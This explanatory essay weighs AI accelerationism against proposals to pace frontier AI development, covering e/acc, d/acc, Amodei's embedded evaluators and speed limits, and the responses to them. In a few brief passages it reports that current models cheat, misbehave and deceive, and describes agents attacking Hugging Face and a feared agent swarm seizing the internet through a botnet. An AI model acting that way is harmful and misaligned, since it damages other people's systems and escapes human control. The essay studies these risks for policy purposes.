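*The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) describes accelerationism as the idea that an elite which has found the mechanism of history should pull the lever "irrespective of democratic deliberation". This captures accelerationism's effect better than its adherents' beliefs. Land doesn't think anyone is pulling a lever, and Verdon wants nobody in control. The paper also treats accelerationists and effective altruists as branches of one ideology, which gives trillions of future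 minds so much weight that people alive today hardly count. But Bostrom's arithmetic about extinction makes giving future people that much weight a reason for caution, and e/acc began as a revolt against effective altruists who had drawn that conclusion.

In Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, former technology executive Mike Brock argues that if people believe technology follows a fixed path, they will stop debating where it should go and leave the decision to those already in charge. His claim that e/acc is a kind of fascism is much less convincing, because fascists wanted an all-powerful state, while e/acc's supporters want a weak one. His own proposal is moderate, since he wants to keep technology under democratic oversight rather than stop it.

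The second step needs more care, because a company can profit from speed that also benefits everyone else. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) think e/acc's "blind faith in markets" is even more worrying than its faith in technology, because competition rewards speed and profit over safety. An invented example shows when they would be right. Suppose a company can earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model two months early, with a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the public $5 trillion. The public's expected loss is $50 billion. But if the company is worth $500 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $5 billion and it will release the model early.

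An accelerationist could answer with the figure Andreessen takes from Nordhaus, that inventors keep only 2% of the value they create. If so, a release that earns the company $10 billion is worth another $490 billion to everyone else, far more than the expected harm, and the market would be too slow. But this answer fails if most of the $10 billion comes from customers who would otherwise have bought a similar model from a rival two months later, because the company then gains a great deal by being first and the public gains very little. This is probably common in a race between companies a few months apart. It is a better reason to distrust the market's pace than the complaint by O'Neill and colleagues that free markets are an eighteenth-century system, since elected legislatures are at least as old.

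They would go further and replace economic growth as a goal, treat AI as a commons and cap the resources it uses. Someone can accept their point about incentives without wanting any of that. For example, making companies insure against disasters would also change the incentives, without changing the rest of the market.

The third and fourth steps raise the question of what counts as consent. Nobody voted on the car or the internet, and requiring public approval for every invention would stop most of them. It is easier to defend a rule that requires a public decision only on risks that people can't avoid by opting out. People who dislike a phone can refuse to buy it, but refusing to use AI doesn't protect them from an AI-designed virus.

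Accelerationists can also claim some democratic consent, because Trump promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI and won. Voters choose a president for many reasons, but that weakens the mandate for any policy, including the ones critics prefer. The democratic objection is stronger against the attempt to block state AI laws. Elected legislatures had passed those laws and the Senate had refused almost unanimously to suspend them, but the president sent lawyers to fight them.

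### Who gains power from regulation

Accelerationists argue that regulation would let officials and the biggest companies set the pace of technological development. They say open competition spreads power more widely.

Regulation tends to favour large firms. If safety tests cost $5 million, they add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. The suspicion that large firms want regulation for this reason is as old as the movement. When Altman told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI wanted to work with the government, some onlookers assumed that he wanted rules to keep competitors out. In August 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back some of their models, Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that cynics saw an attempt to "pull up the drawbridge".

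Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers. The White House plan did something similar by leaving out lower-cost "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The burden would then fall mostly on the richest companies. The exemption will become harder to justify as training gets cheaper, because a low-cost model will eventually be able to do what Mythos did in 2026.

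The warning about officials looks stronger after June 2026. The government shut down two products without publishing its reasons, and it tests models by secret standards. Under the order, it also helps companies choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to the most powerful models. A president could use these powers to reward friends and punish critics. People who think the speed of AI needs public consent have as much reason to be troubled by this as accelerationists do, because voters can't consent to standards and reasons they aren't allowed to see.

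Competition is a weaker remedy for concentrated power than accelerationists suggest. Very few companies could afford to train a frontier model even without regulation, so removing the rules would not add many competitors. Open models do give more people power, but those people include criminals, and wide access makes it harder for anyone to slow down. Accelerationists hardly mind that second effect, because they want nobody to be able to slow down. Other people have to choose how much control they would give up to keep power dispersed.

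### What the public wants

In surveys, few Americans side with accelerationists on AI. In 2025 the polling company Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. In a 2023 poll by YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for regulation, 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up.

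Gallup's wording probably favored slowness. It mentioned the harms that speed might bring but not those that slowness might bring, such as a later cure for cancer or a Chinese lead. If it had mentioned those, more than 9% would surely have chosen speed, but an enormous number of people would have had to change their answers to produce a majority. Many of the same people use chatbots, but that doesn't undermine their answers, since someone can drive to work and still support speed limits.

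These polls make it hard to claim that the public has agreed to the present pace of AI development, though they don't prove that AI should slow down, since a majority can be wrong about what is good for it. They also don't show that the public wants to leave the decision to officials. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, about six in ten Americans had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, and about as many had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it well. People with both doubts have good reason to prefer rules that Congress debates in public and that companies can challenge in court, even though such rules take longer to write than a letter from the Commerce Department.

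## Selective acceleration and deliberate pacing

Gallup asked Americans to choose between fast AI development and rules that might slow it down. Other options include speeding up some technologies while holding others back, or letting AI keep improving but at a limited pace.

### Changing the order of inventions

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development". He doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial value, but he thought people could influence which technologies arrived first. He argued that they should delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against other technologies. In biology, for example, he wanted more work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and he wanted biological weapons delayed as long as possible.

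The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them eventually do. Suppose advanced nanotechnology has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence has a 20% chance, but a superintelligence that turned out well could protect people from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people face both risks, for a total of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. If superintelligence comes first, the total is 20%. Bostrom makes this argument in *Superintelligence*, though the numbers here are invented.

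An accelerationist can therefore use differential development to argue for fast AI, but the argument depends on how quickly the other dangers build up. If the 10% risk from nanotechnology is spread over a century, at about 0.1% a year, delaying AI by a year adds 0.1 percentage points of risk. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it can do harm, but he wanted people to choose its direction deliberately. He called his approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin thinks that places where defence is easier than attack tend to be freer, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example. Where attack is easy,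 frightened people may accept a powerful central authority in return for protection, and better defences would make them less likely to do so.

He divides defence into four kinds. The last column of the table considers how far an attacker could use the same tools.

| Defence against | Examples | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Physical attack and disaster | Local solar power, satellite internet | Some, since armies need power and internet too |
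| Disease | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, vaccines | Filters almost none, but vaccine research can overlap with weapons research |
| Hacking | Tools that find software flaws, mathematical proofs that code is correct | Flaw-finders a great deal, proofs very little |
| Deception | Crowd-written fact-checks, prediction markets | Some, if attackers can flood them with false accounts or money |

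The AI model Mythos's skill at finding software flaws helps both a bank that wants to repair them and a thief who wants to exploit them. Suppose an AI finds 200 flaws in a hospital's software, and staff fix 190 of them before criminals get the same AI. The criminals can still break in through any one of the remaining ten. Defence also depends on how widely the repairs spread, because every hospital has to install them.

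Defenders do better with a head start, and Trump's June 2026 order is meant to give them one by arranging early access for "trusted partners". But someone has to decide who counts as a defender, which gives officials and large companies the central control that Buterin wants to avoid. No one has to make that decision for air filters or proofs of correct code, so d/acc works best for technologies like those.

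d/acc gives less guidance about general-purpose AI models, which can help with nearly any kind of attack or defence. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin proposed first making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that wasn't enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's AI computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. One set of signatures would cover every chip, so no country could exempt its own. The mechanism would be in place before it was needed, like automatic trading halts on stock exchanges, but companies would first have to replace or modify the chips they already own.

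### What the employees asked for

Governments have no such means of slowing AI development. At the end of July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 people have signed, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The statement warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

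The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would require, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down. One such tool would be a reliable way to check what a rival's data centre is doing. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, writes in a comment beside the statement that pacing will work only if it is international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

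The blog post *should we pace ai self improvement* finds three claims in the statement: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to address the danger. Someone could accept all three and still oppose a slowdown today, because the third claim supports having the option, not using it now. An accelerationist has some reason to object even to the option, since a government that has it is more likely to use it.

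*The Pacing of the Frontier* points out that when opponents of the statement say they want AI to go fast, they mean progress that is very fast by historical standards but slow compared with what many signers expect. The two groups may disagree more about how fast AI will progress than about how fast it should. In *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a supporter who missed the chance to sign gives a different reason for wanting a slower pace. The supporter fears that rapid change will strain "our social infrastructure" and wants time to adapt.

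It was still unclear what pacing would consist of. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as controlling when companies in a given country, or worldwide, develop AI above a given level of capability. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes it from a pause, which stops progress and later restarts it. Pacing sets a speed, which can go up when security is good and down when institutions are struggling. Leicht complains that nobody has worked out the details, so opponents attack things that supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits they can't deliver.

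In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a form of deliberate pacing for AI companies. Companies would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop some of its work and warn the others, who would stop related work until they had adequate safeguards. Alaga and Schuett note that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might be an obstacle.

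### Why Amodei changed his mind

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous ones. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do cheat and misbehave, which makes them worth studying.

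He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

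METR's later findings at Anthropic support Amodei's first reason. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The botnet forecast has much less support, since Amodei offers it as a worry rather than a calculation. It should be clear by September 2027 whether he was right.

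Amodei proposes three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts, such as METR's staff, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
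3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei recognizes that delay can do harm. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he thinks even an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

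Bostrom's timing model gives some support for a wait of about that length. If the risk today is 20% and safety research each year removes between half and nine-tenths of the remaining risk, the best wait in the simplest version of the model is between 1.3 and 2.6 years. This result depends heavily on safety research being as productive as Amodei hopes.

### The replies

Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed more cautiously. Parekh also lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as a supporter. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, had spoken against slowing down.

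President Trump told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (NPR, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). The next day he called the idea of a slowdown a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, noted on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the proposal since. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes Trump's refusal mainly to competition with China.

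A president can act quickly, as Trump did in June when he took Anthropic's best models off the market, but he has to know about a danger first. Evaluators inside the companies would help with that, and the administration seems to have partly accepted this. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a White House accord has since advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposed. He also welcomes the administration's plan for a hotline with China to report AI incidents.

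Beijing called the proposal fearmongering and a "Cold War playbook". China has reason to be suspicious, because Amodei wants to negotiate with it while keeping the export controls that deny it advanced chips. A Chinese official could read this as a request to agree to stay in second place. Amodei would answer that the American lead allows American companies to slow down. The disagreement makes a treaty harder, since each government would want the other to give up its advantage first.

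David Sacks gave the reply closest to pure accelerationism. He wrote that the companies were the frontier, so if they did not want superintelligence, they could agree not to build it. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told them to stop seeking an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed a government approval process, saying that product liability and market pressure already discipline companies.

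Sacks is right that any company can slow down alone. Anthropic's answer, quoted in a commentary on Amodei's September essay, is that this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that is missing. Sacks's advice that companies agree with each other is harder to follow, because American antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors to limit output as a serious offence. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. A law setting the same limit for every company would avoid the problem because the companies would not need an agreement.

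From 9 December 2026, the EU will treat software as a product under strict liability, so people it harms will not have to prove that the company was careless. But no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Amodei wants safety regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that neither is enough alone.

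### Five principles for a law

Amodei published Part 2 on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the share sale raised $81 billion, the most ever. In Part 2, Amodei turns from voluntary agreements to legislation.

| Principle | What a law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
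| Testing and auditing | Require tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk |
| Embedded evaluators | Require every frontier company to admit them |
| Speed limit | Make companies wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model helps to improve later ones |
| Pacing | Block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match |

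He wants the government to follow a defined procedure when it blocks a model, "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That would address the main complaint about the June shutdown, when officials published no reasons. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

The speed limit is the newest part. Amodei distinguishes ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, from "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. AI can't do this yet, and he thinks it would be dangerous for a company to allow it. But a waiting period alone wouldn't prevent it, because after the 90 days a company could leave the model to build its successor unless an agency had extended the wait or another rule stopped it.

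In what it calls an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. It has also delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would extend the delay if necessary and that no security incident had caused it.

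### How much time a wait gains

A 14-day wait does not delay progress by 14 days, because researchers can keep using the older model. They lose only the extra speed that the new model would have given them. If the wait lasts $L$ days and the new model would make research $g$ times as fast, the time lost is

$$L\left(1-\frac{1}{g}\right)$$

Suppose each new model makes research one and a half times as fast as the last, and researchers wait 14 days before using it. In those 14 days, they do work with the old model that would take just over nine days with the new one, so they lose less than five days. Over six generations, they would lose 28 days. They would lose 120 days if each wait were 60 days, and 180 if it were 90.

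These figures rest on invented assumptions, but the AI Futures Project's more detailed model gives similar results. Lifland estimates how long each of Amodei's measures would delay two milestones, AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting companies to using 15% of their computing power to develop new capabilities, and give a rough estimate of its effect.

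| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks for automated AI research, 4 weeks for white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait | 2 months for automated AI research, 3.5–5 months for white-collar work |
| 15% cap on computing power | About a year for an intelligence explosion |

The estimates overstate the waits because they assume the rule applies to every small improvement. A real law would cover only "significantly greater" capabilities, and a company could avoid it by making several modest improvements instead of one big one.

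Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because, he reasons, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Both statements are plausible, and Epoch AI's average of seven months for China falls within his range. If Anthropic leads by three months, six weeks is half its lead. But a delay that matters commercially may hardly affect when dangerous AI arrives, because Anthropic and its rivals continue their other research. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggests that the company may simply have finished one round of pretraining and have other uses for its chips until January. Outsiders can't yet rule this out, though embedded evaluators could.

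The table also shows a gap between Amodei's aims and his measures. In September he wanted an extra year or two. Even on generous assumptions, the legal wait would gain at most about five months, so most of the time would have to come from his fifth principle or from longer waits. The fifth principle is hard to apply because someone has to judge whether safety has kept up with capability. Lifland expects people to dispute such judgments and prefers limits on computing power, which inspectors can measure more easily.

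### Why some people want a full stop

Lifland thinks a year or two is far too little for safety, so he wants America to pause and negotiate with China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström says the 14-day offer nearly leaves him speechless. He assumes that six more generations of Claude will lead to an AI that nobody can stop, and calculates that the waits would give humanity 6 × 14 = 84 more days. He generously assumes that no progress happens during the waits. Allowing for progress with the older models, as in the example above, reduces the 84 days to 28.

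Häggström also criticises Amodei for proposing 60 to 90 days for everyone but adopting only 14 at his own company. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic, arguing that stopping alone is a bad bet if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and only a 60% chance when someone else gets there first.

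Those numbers are more useful for judging a longer wait than a complete stop. Suppose that waiting 60 days while its rivals continue makes Anthropic 10 percentage points more likely to lose its lead. Losing the lead adds 20 points of risk, so the wait adds 2 points on average. It is worthwhile if 60 days of extra safety work removes more than 2 points of risk. This doesn't prove that Anthropic should wait 60 days, and the defence of continuing to compete doesn't show that 14 days is right. The example also assumes that Anthropic is safer than its rivals, which the company has an obvious interest in believing.

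### Why should companies decide?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but doesn't think the industry can regulate itself. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of Anthropic's shares. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He thinks Amodei's evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the fraudulent accounts of the energy company Enron. He expects the evaluators either to be paid by the companies they inspect or to earn so much less than those companies' employees that they would soon want jobs there.

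METR took no payment for its Anthropic assessment, which answers part of this objection but not Karpf's point about careers. Part 2 goes further, because a legal requirement would prevent a company from dismissing evaluators it disliked. Having the government pay evaluators from a tax on all frontier companies would remove more of the conflict of interest.

Karpf also says that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues more mildly that calls for pacing may be sincere, but that pacing would also help the leading companies strategically. A benefit to Anthropic is plausible for testing rules, which it already follows in part, but less plausible for the speed limit. If the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, it slows the leading company most, while companies that are catching up can continue. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right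 Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, accepts the need for regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Congress could adopt Amodei's waiting period and set its length without consulting him.

### An accelerationist case for pacing

Even people who want the benefits of AI as soon as possible might prefer frontier AI to develop more slowly. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums this up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a military saying that haste causes mistakes that take longer to fix.

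A simple example shows when this would be true. Suppose AI would bring a set of cures in ten years at full speed, but there is a 30% chance of an accident that makes governments halt development for five years. On average the cures arrive after 11.5 years. If pacing delays them by six months and reduces the chance of such an accident to 10%, they arrive after 11 years on average. In general, pacing brings the benefits forward if

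$$\text{delay from pacing} < \text{fall in the chance of a halt} \times \text{length of the halt}$$

The right-hand side is one year in this case, so an accelerationist should accept any pacing rule that causes less than a year of delay, even without counting the people who would die in the accident.

Nuclear power gives this argument some support, since accidents made people and regulators much more hostile to the technology. The June shutdown also gives it some support. That shutdown lasted twenty days, which is longer than the wait Anthropic has now adopted for research. But no government halted AI development after the attack on Hugging Face. If ordinary accidents don't lead to halts, the argument depends on rare and very large accidents.

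Larsen and Dean's cap may appeal more to accelerationists who care about people alive now. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to develop new capabilities and 19% to serve customers. After reallocation, those shares are 19% and 51%, and safety research gets more too. Hospitals and businesses could then use existing models much more while the frontier moved more slowly. This wouldn't help patients whose cures depend on models that don't exist yet.

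Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", had attacked Amodei's proposal eight days before Rao's article appeared. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, agrees that companies are proceeding without enough care, but he thinks sincere worry has become mixed with "crass self-interest" and elitism. He argues that evolution gave people both selfish and group-minded motives, and that people tell themselves stories that reconcile the two. On this account, Amodei could be honest about his reasons and still be wrong about his motives. Goertzel also rejects the idea that safety means getting powerful AI into the right hands.

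An accelerationist who wants many people to build AI could use this against Rao, since a slowdown designed by today's leaders might help them stay ahead. But mixed motives are a reason to examine a proposal carefully rather than reject it, because the likely effects of a 90-day wait don't depend on why Amodei suggested it. Goertzel also says he has the same conflicting motives, so his theory can't be used to judge whose policy is better.

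### What can happen in ninety days

Amodei says pacing would also give society more time for public deliberation. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The waits Amodei proposes are short compared with the time institutions take to do most things.

| Event | Length |
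|---|---|
| **Anthropic's own wait** | **14 days** |
| Notice of an American drug advisory meeting | At least 15 days |
| Government review under Trump's June order | Up to 30 days |
| **Delay to Anthropic's training run** | **At least 6 weeks** |
| **Legal wait proposed by Amodei** | **60–90 days** |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 11 weeks |
| Amending the EU AI Act | 8 months |
| Time between American national elections | 2 years |
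| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months |
| Doctorate | 5 or 6 years |

A 14-day wait would have ended before METR was a fifth of the way through its assessment. Two weeks is enough to run prepared tests and look for obvious problems, but not to investigate a surprising result. Ninety days would cover a whole assessment like METR's and leave officials almost two weeks to read it and decide whether to extend the wait. A government could only use that time well if it already had trained staff, suitable tests and the legal power to block a model. A legislature that first had to write a law would get very little from it. Even the five months that several legal waits might gain is less time than the EU needed to amend an existing law.

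The wait would also do little for someone whose job is at risk. It restricts the use of a new model in AI research, but the company could still sell the model to employers on the first day. Later models would be delayed, probably by a few months, which is not long enough to retrain for most skilled trades.
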